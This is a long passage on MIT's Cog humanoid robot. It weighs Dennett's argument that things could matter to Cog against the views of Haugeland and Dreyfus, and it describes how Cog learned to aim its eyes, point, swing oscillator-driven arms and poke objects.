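Since Haugeland's 1985 argument had left out robots, Dennett asked whether he would concede that something could matter to Cog. The argument takes up one paragraph of the paper, and its steps are these:

1. Cog's designers will give it preferences that are not arbitrary, and will make it as responsible as possible for its own welfare.
2. Anything with such preferences can be "bothered" when something thwarts them and "pleased" when something furthers them.
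3. These are the same reasons that people have for saying that things matter to themselves and to other creatures.
4. Neither Cog's material nor its origin is a reason to discount them, since vitalism and origin chauvinism are mistakes.
5. Anyone who denies that things matter to Cog must therefore give some other reason, so most of the burden of proof, if not all of it, moves to the sceptic.

The conclusion is weaker than a claim that things do matter to Cog, but stronger than anything Dennett could have said about a chess program. In Dennett's view, a chess program already wants to win, but losing doesn't damage it or make it less able to do anything else. If Cog smashed an elbow motor, it could no longer reach for things, so it couldn't get much of what it was designed to seek. The words "not arbitrary" and "welfare" in step 1 express this difference.

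Step 3 is harder to defend as Dennett stated it, with reasons that are "exactly parallel". People think a burn matters to a dog partly because the dog yelps and then avoids the stove. They also know that the dog has nerves much like theirs and shares ancestry with them. Cog would share some of the behaviour but none of the biology. Under step 4, the biology does not matter in itself, but it can still be good evidence. Even a functionalist has more reason to expect the processes involved in human pain in an animal with a similar brain than in a machine that engineers designed from scratch.

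The behaviour is also weaker evidence in Cog's case, because the team had a reason to make the robot look as if it wanted things. Cog was to learn from untrained visitors, who Dennett hoped would give it hours of free teaching. They would do so only if they could recognise what it wanted and feared. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) reported that Cog's cameras would turn to a person entering the room and follow her, and that even people who knew how the robot worked found this unsettling. But he described the cameras as "unseeing", and said that the involuntary feeling that somebody is there when we are looked at is usually right in the natural world but can easily mislead us.

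So a sceptic has some grounds for caution at step 3 without being a vitalist or an origin chauvinist. But Dennett was right to demand that the sceptic say what the dog has that Cog would lack, rather than treat it as obvious that nothing could matter to a machine.

Dennett (1994) also discussed Cog in *Get Real*, a reply to fourteen essays on his work. He imagined Cog with a thorn in its finger. Cog finds the thorn, recognises it as something bad, is moved to take it out, and quickly succeeds. A philosopher then objects that Cog lacks "intrinsic intentionality", meaning that its inner states are not about anything in their own right. Dennett said that this objection would not impress the Cog team unless the philosopher could also show that a robot without intrinsic intentionality would blunder about, fail to learn, or destroy itself. He allowed that some good philosophy of mind might be of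 no use to the team.

This is a sensible demand for an engineer to make. But as a test of whether anything matters to Cog, it rules out from the start any difference that does not show in what the robot can do, and critics of functionalism claim that such differences exist. Dreyfus could still have accepted the demand, because he had predicted that machines without human concerns would fail at ordinary tasks.

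### Whose preferences?

Another reply to Dennett is that Cog's preferences would really be its designers'. The designers had decided, for example, that faces would "pop out" at Cog as objects of special interest and that it would "want" to keep its "mother" in view. Dennett reported that several graduate students were candidates for the role of mother, and that Cog could have a whole team of mothers.

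Breeders selected guard dogs for the wish to guard, for their own purposes, but nobody concludes that the breeders are the ones who want to guard the yard. People did not choose to dislike pain or enjoy sugar either. If a robot's preferences cannot be its own because designers put them there, the same reasoning casts doubt on the preferences that evolution gave to animals. Dennett's plan to copy what Cog learned into a second robot gives another reason to doubt the objection. If the first Cog learned to protect its elbows, the second would start with the same software, and it would be strange to say that the first cared about its elbows while the second only carried out orders.

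Dreyfus's objection that values only give a program more facts to look up is better, because it does not depend on where a preference comes from. The elbow alarm partly avoids this objection, because it makes the arm stop rather than storing the sentence "bumps are bad". But the alarm goes off only when something touches the elbow. To avoid bumps in an unfamiliar room, Cog would have to notice the table edge and the half-open drawer beforehand and ignore the colour of the curtains. If Cog's preference for undamaged elbows made the drawer stand out, as the jockey's bereavement stood out to Dreyfus's bettor, the preference would play the role that Dreyfus assigned to human concerns. If the programmers had to supply a list of dangerous objects, the preference would only give Cog more facts to look up, as Dreyfus objected.

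The Cog team could in principle have tried this by letting the robot learn at one table and then moving it to another with different objects. A success would have involved only the robot's elbows, and Dreyfus could have pointed out that human concerns extend to everything people do. But it would still have counted against his claim that adding preferences to a machine only adds facts.

### Cartoon pain

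Dennett expected some critics to say that Cog's pains would only be imitations. He admitted that they might be crude and one-dimensional, and said critics could call them "cartoon" pleasures and pains if they liked. But he said that the same might be true of the pleasures and pains of clams and houseflies. Earlier in the paper, he had remarked that cartoons are real films, even if no cartoon could be a great film, and that roboticists who created only a second-rate artificial consciousness would still have won.

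Whether the comparison helps depends on what pain is. If pain consists only in playing the right part in a system, then a simple version of that part is a simple pain, just as a cartoon is a real film because anything that shows moving pictures is a film. But pain may also need something else, in which case a simple version of the part may not be pain at all, just as a drawing of a fire gives off no heat. People disagree about whether clams and houseflies feel anything, so those examples don't settle the question.

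In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett dealt with the missing ingredient more directly. He imagined a table with living things on one side, from single sense cells up to human beings, and artificial things of matching complexity on the other, with Cog at the top. All of them are sensitive to something. Most people believe that somewhere on the way up, perhaps around fish, mere sensitivity becomes sentience, or real feeling. He wrote their belief as an equation:

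sentience = sensitivity + X

Brooks had jokingly called X "the Juice". He suspected that existing robots did not have it yet, but Dennett gathered that the roboticists agreed with him that adding it would require no radically new discovery. Dennett thought that there was no X, and that the idea of a basic animal consciousness that some animals have and plants lack is an illusion. In his view, increasingly complicated kinds of sensitivity would eventually be all that anyone could mean by feeling.

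If Dennett is right, no one can draw a line between cartoon pain and real pain, only between simpler and more complicated cases. How much anything could matter to Cog would then depend heavily on how simple Cog is, and he wrote in the same paper that existing robots were surely no more sophisticated than single-celled organisms. Someone who accepts his whole theory could therefore conclude that a bumped elbow would matter to the Cog of 1995 about as much as a drop of acid matters to an amoeba. The paper does not estimate how much more sophisticated the finished robot would have been.

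### What Haugeland came to require

Haugeland's 2006 interview with Pagondiotis does not mention Cog or Dennett, but it suggests how Haugeland would have answered Dennett. He distinguished two ways one thing can be about another. A map is about Paris because people use it as a map of Paris, so it borrows its meaning from them. He called this derivative intentionality. Original intentionality is not borrowed, and at least some human thought must have it, or there would be nothing to borrow from.

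*Authentic intentionality* (2002) develops Haugeland's account of where original intentionality comes from. The interview illustrates it with science. A claim can be about the world only if the world can show it to be wrong. When a measurement contradicts a physicist's theory, she repeats the measurement, checks the equipment or revises the theory. Someone who did not give a damn about the contradiction could not be a scientist. Sometimes all repairs fail for years, and she has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory, which may be her life's work. Haugeland thought that distinctively human intentionality requires that at least some people can take this much responsibility.

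Haugeland did not think anything could matter to a computer, because it cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. One might reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is only following a rule of higher priority. Haugeland called that "absurd, and even vile". By this standard, Cog's funny bones would not persuade him. If the elbow alarm made Cog stop reaching for a cup, one routine would have overridden another, and Cog would not have decided whether the cup was worth a damaged elbow.

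None of this relies on vitalism or origin chauvinism, so step 4 of Dennett's argument does not refute it. Haugeland was not defending a special property of brains. Searle had argued that a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules understands no Chinese, and that a computer therefore understands none either. Haugeland thought this was irrelevant because the man is only one part of the system, and it is the whole system that might understand. In *Understanding*, Haugeland tried to develop a view of intentionality that kept the most important insights of both Dennett and Searle.

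His standard is very high, though, and it applies to something other than what Dennett was claiming. A thorn in a dog's paw matters to the dog, even though the dog has presumably never taken responsibility for its values. Dennett compared Cog with houseflies and clams, and Cog could have met Dennett's standard without being able to understand why the woman with the rat in her jeans was embarrassed. Haugeland's 1985 claim that nothing matters to a GOFAI system covers both levels of mattering, which is one reason Dennett's answer can seem either decisive or irrelevant, depending on which level the reader has in mind.

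Haugeland's confidence about computers is also open to question. A computer cannot refuse its top-priority program, just as a person cannot refuse to have her neurons fire according to the laws of chemistry. If she can still refuse an order while her neurons follow those laws, a machine might be able to refuse an instruction while its processors run their code correctly. To defend his view, Haugeland would have to explain why this comparison fails, but in the interview he only expresses disgust at a related idea.

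### What Cog could say, and what people might owe it

J. R. Lucas, a philosopher who spoke at the same meeting, held that if a robot were really conscious, people would have to be prepared to believe what it said about its inner states. Dennett thought Cog was quite likely to put people in that position. The team could use a bank of monitors to see what each camera saw and what each processor was doing, but at first the recordings would be almost as hard to interpret as brain scans. Cog would also keep redesigning itself, so its builders could not assume they knew what a part was doing just because they had made it. Dennett predicted that if Cog ever managed a sensible conversation, its account of what it was doing and feeling would rival that of the people at the monitors.

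John Cornwell, of Cambridge, asked whether it was a problem that the team could see all of Cog's inner states, since philosophers have often thought that consciousness involves incorrigibility, meaning that nobody else can correct a person about her own present experience. In Dennett's reply, the designers set up Cog to say "it's green" when it is in a certain state, alpha. After a period of learning, Cog says "it's green" in a state that only resembles alpha, so the words may now mean something slightly different. The designers cannot settle this from their original plans, and what Cog says becomes increasingly important evidence. Dennett called this "a sort of limited incorrigibility".

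The example is persuasive for colours because the team can hold up a green card and see what Cog says. Nobody can check a report of a feeling this way. If visitors taught Cog to say "that hurts" whenever its elbow alarm went off, the sentence would reliably report the alarm, but it would give people who doubted that the alarm hurt no reason to doubt it less. Cog's testimony could therefore make it an authority on its own activity long before it gave anyone a reason to believe that Cog had feelings.

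Dennett said that more than a few people on the project were already wondering what obligations they might come to have to Cog. He argued that if Cog's pains mattered to it, they should matter to people too for that reason. If the alarm were a pain, the students would be training Cog's elbow by hurting Cog, perhaps hundreds of times. But if the pain were like a housefly's, most people would not worry much, judging by how they treat houseflies. Dennett's argument does not establish how strong the obligation would be, which the students would have needed to know.

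The team's more immediate worry was how to stop Cog safely. They had installed three large red buttons for stopping the robot if it endangered a person or itself. If a button simply cut the power, Cog would slump and its arms would crash down on whatever lay below. The team had not agreed on what Cog should do instead, or whether it should drop what it was holding. Dennett presented this as a practical design problem and did not ask whether being stopped would be bad for Cog.

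### An argument about an unfinished robot

Dennett's answer to Haugeland is almost entirely in the future tense. He acknowledged this in a way when he introduced the philosophical part of his paper by proposing to treat Cog merely as an aid to thought experiments. One could object that philosophers did not need a real robot for that, since anybody could have imagined one with preferences and a sensitive elbow, and science fiction writers had imagined much more.

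Dennett's reply is in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, which a robotics journal published in 1997. He told roboticists that they were doing philosophy without realising it, and in some respects doing it better than philosophers. In a philosopher's thought experiment, the batteries never run down and everything behaves as the theory predicts. He quoted Ronald de Sousa's description of much philosophy as "intellectual tennis without a net". A roboticist has to make the robot work, and can be surprised when it does not. Dennett conceded that the net varied in height, because when a robot fails, its builders adjust it or choose an easier task until they have something that works. He approved of this as a way of exploring, though it means that a successful demonstration may show only that some version of a task was achievable.

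Dennett wanted Cog to show curiosity, fear, hope, pleasure and friendship, and he wanted the team to achieve this as evolution had, by adding more of the same kinds of mechanism. He would even have been glad to see Cog develop paranoia, or ignore everything on its left as some brain-damaged patients do, if the cause was a breakdown nobody had programmed. Such a fault would have been better evidence that Cog was organised somewhat like a person than a programmed smile would.

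Part of the 1994 argument holds even if Cog was never finished. An imaginary robot is enough to show that being made of metal or coming from a laboratory does not by itself prevent a robot from having cares. But the shift in the burden of proof depends on step 1, the prediction that engineers can give a robot preferences of the right kind and make it largely responsible for its own welfare. Until a robot like the one Dennett described exists, a sceptic who shares Dreyfus's doubts about giving a machine human concerns does not have to explain why nothing would matter to such a robot.

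## What Cog's eyes and arms learned to do, 1994 to 2003

A robot must be able to look at things and reach for them before it can protect its elbows, and the team spent much of the decade on these skills. There was never a single finished version of Cog. In *The Cog Project*, Brooks (1997) wrote that the robot had been operational "in one form or another" for over three years, while its builders kept revising its hardware and software.

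### The body and its computers

By 1998 Cog was shaped like a person from the waist up and had 21 degrees of freedom (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998, *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*). Later counts are slightly higher. *Learning About Objects Through Action* (Fitzpatrick, Metta and colleagues) gives 22, with seven in the head, six in each arm and the rest in the torso. *Teaching an Old Robot New Tricks* (Marjanović, 2003) gives 24, because the right arm by then ended in a simple hand with two more. The left arm ended in a paddle. A fixed steel base held the robot at the eye level of an average adult.

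Besides its four cameras, the head carried gyroscopes that measured how fast it was turning. Other sensors measured the position of each joint and the force on it. The team mounted microphones around the head at various times, though Marjanović used none in his own work. He had been on the project from the start. In June 1993 Brooks gave him one of Lakoff's books and suggested that he design the image-capture circuits for "the new robot".

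The computer changed more than the body did. According to MIT News, by 1998 Cog's brain consisted of many sets of computers, each serving a different part of the robot's "nervous system", and the team had placed most of them off the robot to avoid engineering problems. Marjanović worked with 28 ordinary PC processors running at 200 to 800 MHz, with at least 128 megabytes each. Together they had at least 56 times the working memory Cog had in 1994, far more than the factor of ten that had worried Dennett.

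### Learning to look

For a saccade, Cog's software had to convert a position in the wide-angle image into a movement of the eye. Marjanović and two other graduate students, Brian Scassellati and Matthew Williamson, had the robot learn this conversion by practice. Calculating it from the shape of the lens and the layout of the motors would have been difficult because a wide-angle lens distorts the picture towards its edges, and the calculation would have gone wrong whenever a camera slipped. *Self-Taught Visually-Guided Pointing for a Humanoid Robot* (1996) describes the method.

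The robot stored what it learned in a 17-by-17 table laid over the image. Each entry held the eye movement for a target at that position, and the software interpolated for targets between positions. The table started with rough values that assumed no distortion. In each trial, the robot picked a random patch of the image, moved the eye by the amount given in the table, and searched the new image for the same patch.

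If a patch of a poster appears 40 pixels to the right of centre, the table might turn the eye 30 degrees. If the patch is still five pixels to the right afterwards, the movement was too small, and the software increases the nearby entries in the table. After 2,000 trials the average miss was less than one pixel in an image 128 pixels wide. Each pixel of the wide camera covered nearly a degree, so a miss of that size left the target well within the narrow camera's 20-degree view.

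The distance of the patch from the centre of the image served as the error, so nobody had to score the robot's attempts. Dreyfus had accepted that learning by trial and error works for this kind of problem, as it does for board games.

About two years before the MIT News report, the team gave Cog a new head with completely different mechanics. A hand-calculated conversion would have failed on the new head, but Scassellati said that the team ran the same software again and the robot "basically relearned how to saccade". This modestly supports Dennett's idea that it is easier to let a robot acquire an ability than to build it in by hand.

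The other eye movements were simpler. Smooth pursuit keeps a moving object in view without jumps. The software took a small patch from the centre of the image, found the best match for it in the next image, and drove the eyes towards the match at a speed that depended on how far the patch had moved. Vergence turns the eyes inwards to suit an object's distance, as when a person looks at her own finger. Cog's software found matching patches in the two eyes' images and moved the eyes until the patches were in the same place in both images.

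Two reflexes steadied the picture while the head moved. One copied the human vestibulo-ocular reflex, which lets a person read a sign while shaking her head. Gyroscopes measured the head's rotation, and the eyes turned the opposite way. If the eyes turned too little, the image still slid, and the robot could use that motion to correct the strength of the reflex. Brooks and colleagues reported that this learned correction worked better than the usual image processing and needed less computation. The second, the optokinetic reflex, used only the image's motion and handled slower movements.

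Robert Irie, another student, used Cog's eyes to train its hearing. Things that make a noise often move too. When the robot heard a sound and saw something moving, the software treated the location of the movement as the true source of the sound and adjusted a map of where sounds come from. The robot could then turn its head towards a noise. The adjustment would be wrong whenever something else had made the noise, but over many trials the correct pairings should outweigh such mistakes.

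By 1998, the robot could do the first things on the chart in the 1993 memo. It trained its saccades on random patches, and became as good at looking at a smudge on a blank wall as at a face. This bears on the dispute over mattering because accurate aim gave the robot no reason to look at one thing rather than another. The team handled the choice of target separately, with programs that made faces and other features stand out.

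### From looking to pointing

Pointing at a seen object is harder to learn than looking at it. When the eye misses, the error is directly visible in the image. The camera can also show how many pixels the hand is from the target, but that distance doesn't indicate which way to correct a shoulder or an elbow. Marjanović, Scassellati and Williamson worked around this by reusing the eye map.

The robot first looked at a target using the saccade map it had already learned, so the direction of its gaze gave the target's position. A second map, nearly useless at first, converted gaze direction into an arm posture, and the arm swung out to that posture in a single movement. The software found the hand in the image by detecting motion.

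The robot was still looking at the target, so a perfect reach would have put its hand in the centre of the picture. If the hand appeared, say, 20 pixels to the left, the software used the saccade map to find the eye movement needed to look at it. This converted the error into an angle of gaze, the same measure the arm map took as input. The posture the robot had just tried was the right one for a target that much further to the left, so the software corrected the arm map accordingly. The robot then withdrew its arm and tried again. After about three hours of practice by itself, it could point at what it saw.

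The students gave the robot no measurements of its arm and no coordinates for the room. The work is the clearest case on Cog of one ability making another easier to learn. Brooks and colleagues called this bootstrapping, compared it to the way early forms of a baby's behaviour prepare for later ones, and took it as evidence for their developmental approach. That seems fair for these two skills, which suited each other because both concern the direction of a target from the head. It is less clear what a robot could reuse in this way to get from pointing to "body-based metaphors".

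The skill was limited to pointing, which requires only a direction. Picking up a cup also requires judging its distance and closing the hand on it. Cog did not use vision to guide its arm during a movement, only to improve later attempts. It pointed because the program for that experiment made it point at whatever it had just looked at, whereas a baby who points at a biscuit usually wants it or wants somebody else to notice it.

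### Arms like springs

Most industrial robots have stiff arms that go exactly where the controller sends them, which is dangerous for anyone standing in the way. Each joint of Cog's arms had what engineers call a series elastic actuator, a motor connected to its load through a spring. The spring absorbs knocks, and its stretch shows how much force the joint is exerting. Williamson (1998), in *Neural Control of Rhythmic Arm Movements*, gives the rule that set the force at each joint:

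u = k(θᵥ − θ) − b·dθ/dt

Here u is the turning force (torque) at the joint, θ is the joint's actual angle, and θᵥ is its equilibrium angle, where it would come to rest if nothing disturbed it. The stiffness k determines how hard the joint pulls back towards θᵥ, and the damping b resists fast movement. The program could change θᵥ, k and b. If a visitor pushed Cog's forearm down a few degrees, the arm gave way and pushed back gently, then returned when she let go. To move the arm, the program shifted θᵥ, and the joint followed as if pulled by a rubber band.

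For rhythmic movements, Williamson shifted θᵥ with an oscillator, a small circuit of two simulated neurons that Kiyotoshi Matsuoka had analysed in 1985. Each joint had its own oscillator, which obeyed these equations:

τ₁·dx₁/dt = −x₁ − βv₁ − ω[x₂]⁺ − Σⱼ hⱼ[gⱼ]⁺ + c

τ₂·dv₁/dt = −v₁ + [x₁]⁺

τ₁·dx₂/dt = −x₂ − βv₂ − ω[x₁]⁺ − Σⱼ hⱼ[gⱼ]⁻ + c

τ₂·dv₂/dt = −v₂ + [x₂]⁺

y = [x₁]⁺ − [x₂]⁺

θᵥ = y + θₚ

The variables x₁ and x₂ are the firing rates of the two neurons, and v₁ and v₂ measure how fatigued each has become. The notation [x]⁺ means x when x is positive and zero otherwise, since a neuron's output cannot be negative. The constant β sets how strongly fatigue holds a neuron back, and ω sets how strongly each neuron suppresses the other. Williamson used 2.5 for both. The constant c is a steady excitation that determines the size of the oscillations, and the circuit does not oscillate when c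 is zero. The time constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how fast firing and fatigue change. Each input gⱼ is the joint's angle or torque with any constant offset removed, and hⱼ is its weight. The input's positive part [gⱼ]⁺ goes to one neuron and its negative part [gⱼ]⁻ to the other, so it favours one neuron over the other. The output y moves the equilibrium angle back and forth about a fixed posture θₚ.

Without any input, the circuit's two neurons fire alternately. As the first neuron fires, it suppresses the second, but its fatigue v₁ builds up and its rate falls until it can no longer suppress the second. The second then fires and suppresses the first, which recovers. One neuron bends the joint and the other straightens it, so the forearm swings. A smaller τ₁ makes the swings faster.

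Input from the joint changes the circuit's timing. If something swings the forearm a little faster than the circuit's own rhythm, the joint signal reverses early each time and the other neuron becomes active sooner. Within about a cycle the circuit runs at the faster rate, an effect engineers call entrainment. Williamson measured an oscillator with a natural frequency of 7 radians a second, or a little over one swing a second. He found that, with no change to its settings, it could lock on to inputs from 1.5 to 35 radians a second if the signal was strong enough.

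### Pendulums, a Slinky and a crank

Williamson first tested the oscillators on a single joint holding a pendulum. A mass on a spring has a resonant frequency at which a small push keeps it swinging. If the joint drives a load with inertia I, the motion follows

I·d²θ/dt² + b·dθ/dt + kθ = kθᵥ

and the resonant frequency is √(k/I). A pendulum adds the pull of gravity, which raises the frequency. People seem to find this frequency without thinking about it when they swing something in the hand, and it costs them the least energy.

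The joint could also find the load's resonant frequency, because the oscillator and the load drive each other. The load follows θᵥ with a lag that depends on how fast it is swinging, and the timing of the oscillator's response to the load's angle also depends on that speed. The pair can therefore settle only at a speed where the two timings agree. With the oscillator's natural frequency at 7 radians a second, the robot swung pendulums at their resonant frequencies over a range from 5 to 9. Above 9 it swung them too slowly, which Williamson attributed to the limits of the motors. In his simulations of a simple mass, the oscillator did not tune to resonant frequencies below its own natural frequency, and the mass moved at about the oscillator's frequency instead.

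The simplest example of an object coordinating Cog's movements is the Slinky, a toy made of a long loose coil that pours from one hand to the other. Cog held one end in each hand and moved only its elbows. Each elbow had its own oscillator, and the two oscillators were not connected. Each oscillator's only input was the torque at its own joint, which rose as the coil piled up in that hand and fell as it poured out.

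As the Slinky's weight shifted from one of Cog's hands to the other, the two oscillators received torque signals that rose and fell at the same rate but in opposite directions. Each oscillator locked on to its own signal, so the hands moved at the same rate and in opposition, which is how one plays with the toy. When Williamson switched the torque signals off, the arms drifted out of step. He adds in *Rhythmic Robot Arm Control Using Oscillators* that if someone moved one hand faster, the other sped up to match, and that if someone stopped both hands and let go, they were moving in opposition again within one cycle.

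The program contained no description of the Slinky, or even of the fact that there were two arms. Like Brooks's insects, which had worked without a map, the system relied on the physical world for some of its control. Williamson pointed out that operating a Slinky is obviously very simple, because the two arms only have to move out of phase. The interesting part was how quickly the arms recovered from interference.

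Turning a crank is harder, because the crank forces the shoulder and the elbow to move together along a circle. The usual method calculates the path of each joint from the length of the arm and the position of the crank. Williamson drove the shoulder at a constant rate and gave the elbow an oscillator that received the elbow's angle. The shoulder's motion pushed the crank, the crank moved the elbow, and the elbow's oscillator matched the rhythm and began to help turn the crank. When the angle signal was off, the two joints worked against each other and the crank did not turn.

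The arm needed some help to turn the crank. Williamson added a small flywheel to carry the crank round, and limited the torque at the arm's most powerful joint, which had been forcing the arm out of its rhythm before it could settle. He also chose the posture about which the arm moved and the approximate size of its swings. The method failed if he changed the crank's length or position very much, but it coped well with knocks and changes of speed, which would have required new calculations in a conventional system. Williamson's doctoral thesis, *Robot arm control exploiting natural dynamics* (1999), develops the approach at length.

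This resembles what Dreyfus called coping, since the elbow adjusts to the crank as it goes, without consulting facts or rules about cranks. But Dreyfus's expert driver also notices which features of a situation call for a response. In these experiments, Williamson did that for the robot. He decided that the Slinky needed torque signals at both elbows and the crank needed an angle signal at one, and he set the arm up accordingly. If he had put the crank into Cog's hand while the robot was set up for the Slinky, the oscillators would not have registered the change of task. A stalled crank would not have disappointed Cog either, since no part of the system represented turning the crank as a goal.

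### Poking things to find out what they are

Near the end of the project, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had Cog learn about objects. They and their colleagues complained that most robots only react to events, when they should also have an internal drive to explore. They proposed that a robot first learn to tell its own body from the rest of the world, then learn how its actions affect objects, and finally learn to interpret how objects affect one another and what people do with them.

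The first difficulty was finding the object. In a camera image, a white cube on a pale table has faint edges, while the table's grain may have strong edges that belong to no object. People easily tell the cube from the table, but the machine vision of the time was poor at it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had Cog find the object by hitting it. When Cog swept its arm over the table, the arm was the first thing to move in the image. When it hit the object, the moving area suddenly spread near the end of the arm. The software treated everything that had been moving before contact as background, including the arm, and took the newly moving area to be the object. It then filled in the gaps, because the middle of a plain surface shows little visible motion.

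This reverses the usual order, in which a robot must recognise an object before deciding what to do with it. It also supports Dennett's hunch that builders of real robots find solutions that people writing simulations would overlook. A simulation's programmer already knows where each object ends, so would be unlikely to think of hitting one to find out.

Cog then learned how four objects roll: an orange juice bottle, a toy car, a cube and a coloured ball. It hit each object about a hundred times, roughly 25 times with each of four motions that the team named pull in, side tap, push away and back slap. After every hit, the software measured the angle between the object's long axis and the direction in which it moved, and added the result to a tally for that object. A toy car usually rolls along its length, while a bottle on its side rolls at right angles to its length, so their tallies peak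 at different angles. A ball has no real long axis and rolls in whichever direction the robot hits it.

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an object lets an animal do, as a chair lets a person sit. Fitzpatrick and colleagues regarded the tallies as a simple kind of learned affordance. To test the tallies, they put one of the known objects in front of Cog and had the robot choose the hit most likely to make it roll. The software recognised the object by its colours and estimated which way it was pointing, with an error of 10 to 25 degrees. In 100 trials, the robot made 15 mistakes. Twelve came from clumsy control, as when the arm touched the car too early and knocked it out of view. In the other three, the software misjudged where the object was or which way it was pointing.

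The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random hit would have worked. The same paper makes such a comparison for Babybot, a robot at the University of Genoa that learned from about 70 pushes which way a toy would slide. Babybot's errors were spread over nearly all directions when it used random starting positions and were close to zero when it used the learned ones. For Cog, the paper reports only what it calls a simple qualitative test. Since an action chosen at random would sometimes roll a car and nearly always roll a ball, the 85 successes probably overstate how much learning helped.

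Cog could also use its tallies to interpret a person's action. When somebody poked the toy car, the software compared the car's movement with the effects of the robot's own four hits and identified the action by the closest match. Cog could later reproduce the effect on the same car, even if the person had pushed it sideways, against its usual way of rolling. Because the software compared only what happened to the car, it did not have to analyse how a human arm moves.

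Of all the abilities described so far, this one comes closest to answering Dreyfus's complaint about stored facts. Cog learned that cars roll lengthwise by hitting them, without anyone typing it in, and stored the result in a form that directly guided its next hit. But Cog had no use for a rolling car in the way a tired person has a use for a chair. The experimenters chose the four kinds of hit, decided that the angle to the long axis mattered, and set the goal of making things roll. Cog also made each kind of hit a nearly equal number of times, which suggests a training schedule more than curiosity, although the paper had called for robots with a drive to explore.

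### How the parts fitted together

The team saw early on that a collection of abilities would not by itself make an agent. In 1998 Brooks and colleagues listed the robot's abilities, including learning to grasp objects by their stiffness, and called them "components for higher level behaviors" that they were beginning to put together. They could not yet explain how subsystems with different or conflicting goals could act "with coherence and stability". They also asked how the robot could use old skills in new settings and combine them with new ones, and how to measure the performance of such an integrated system.

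Their first question bears directly on whether anything could matter to Cog. A robot that only turns a crank never has to rank crank-turning against anything else. Suppose Cog is turning the crank when a visitor holds out a toy car, and its elbow is about to hit the table. A robot of the kind Dennett described would act on its preferences, perhaps saving the elbow first and then looking at the visitor. The eye, arm and poking programs each worked towards a target set by their programmers, and none could weigh its target against another's. The fixed order of layers in Brooks's insects is practical for a robot with three behaviours, but a robot that keeps learning new ones would need some way to settle conflicts its designers had not foreseen.

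Five years later, Marjanović wrote that most projects of this kind develop a few components and neglect how the pieces would fit together. In his thesis, he tried to supply the missing framework by joining the robot's vision, touch and muscles in one system. A trainer could use it to teach the robot new actions and when to perform them.

Training began with the robot moving its joints to learn how each one responded to commands. The trainer then rewarded it when it happened to be doing something she wanted, such as pointing its finger. The software compared the joint positions at rewarded and unrewarded moments and kept those that differed. Finally, it compared sensor readings around each rewarded action with readings from the rest of the time to find its cue. Marjanović used this method to train Cog to point when it felt a touch on its hand and to reach outward when it saw a red ball. He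 also trained a separate response to a green tube.

This goes a step beyond the earlier experiments, because Cog learned both the action and when to perform it by interacting with a person, and Marjanović had programmed neither. He called the framework by no means complete, and said it could learn only a simple class of actions in response to a simple class of stimuli. He had hoped to teach Cog to make pancakes from a box of mix on an electric griddle, with a spatula bolted to the end of one arm. Children can do this easily, and engineers could have built a special machine for it fifty years earlier, but Cog could not learn it. By his account, "none of the grandest goals of the Cog Project came to fruition", and the robot could not yet learn any real task that people find simple.

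Cog's skills may have stayed in separate programs partly because of how a university laboratory divides its work. A doctoral student needs a problem that one person can finish, and making everybody else's programs work together is not obviously one. Marjanović shared the robot with Fitzpatrick and Metta in its last years. In his acknowledgements, he regretted having been so intent on finishing his thesis that the three never collaborated on anything more exciting than "keeping the robot bolted together". Fitzpatrick and Metta had taught Cog how a toy car rolls, and Marjanović had taught it to reach out when it saw a red ball, but they never combined the two skills in one program.

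## What was built of Cog's pains, wants and social responses

Dennett's argument depended on a robot with alarms, preferences and a wish for company. The programs that aimed Cog's eyes and swung its arms provided none of these. The MIT group built some of these features, mostly in a second robot. But in the early years no student would take on the system Dennett had described in most detail, which was meant to register and avoid harm.

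### The job no student wanted

In the year the project began, Dennett had a visiting research fellow, Nikola Grahek, who specialised in pain. Bryson recalls that Dennett brought Grahek to several of the Cog group's meetings and arranged for him to give a seminar on how pain works and why it is important. Brooks, who supervised the students loosely, asked them whether Cog would need something like pain, if only to protect itself, but none was eager to work on it.

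Bryson can only guess why. The students may have associated pain with suffering and evil, and thought that robots should be beyond such things. They may also have found it implausible that a machine could be in pain, and even more implausible that one of them could prove it in a dissertation. A student who taught Cog to point could measure how far the hand was from the target, but nobody knew how to measure whether a robot was in pain, so the worry about proof is understandable. But Brooks had suggested something more modest, a system for self-protection, which a student could have tested by counting how often Cog hit the table before and after training, without claiming that Cog felt anything.

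Dennett had already written about the subject in a 1978 essay, "Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain". According to Bryson, it includes a diagram of what scientists then knew about how people process pain and how anaesthetics and painkillers interfere with this. Dennett's objection was to the ordinary concept of pain, although his title seems to rule out what Brooks was suggesting. He argued that people's beliefs about pain contradict one another, so no robot could satisfy them all. For example, patients on certain drugs report that they are aware of a pain but do not mind it. If pain is awful by definition, these patients are not in pain, but if people cannot be mistaken about their own pain, they are. A robot that behaved like the patients would fail to satisfy one of these beliefs because the two conflict in such cases.

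Bryson did not come across the essay until shortly before she wrote her recollections in 2006. She thinks she would have been tempted to take the job if she had understood earlier how closely pain is related to consciousness and how much medical research there is on it. She may have missed the essay partly because Dennett recommended very little reading by the time of Cog. He had once given AI students long lists of papers, and found that they read them and stopped doing interesting work.

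### Protection without pain

Cog had hardware to protect it. *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, lists limit switches, pressure sensors and thermal sensors among its inputs. The springs in the arms provided much of the protection, and Scassellati's *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2001) points out that they needed no sensing or computation. That is good engineering, because a spring still gives way when the software has crashed. But the robot learns nothing from a spring. If Cog's forearm struck the edge of a table, the arm yielded, and the next reach could follow the same path and hit the table again.

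A system that functioned as pain does would have to weigh harm against other things and learn from it. Suppose Cog's shoulder motor is getting hot. A simple cut-out switches the motor off at a fixed temperature, whatever the robot is doing. A system that weighed the harm might keep the arm going for a few seconds to finish handing over a cup, but rest it much sooner if Cog were only waving. Cog would also learn to avoid the posture that had strained the shoulder. Such a system would need to compare a hot shoulder with a bumped elbow, which a separate switch on each part cannot do.

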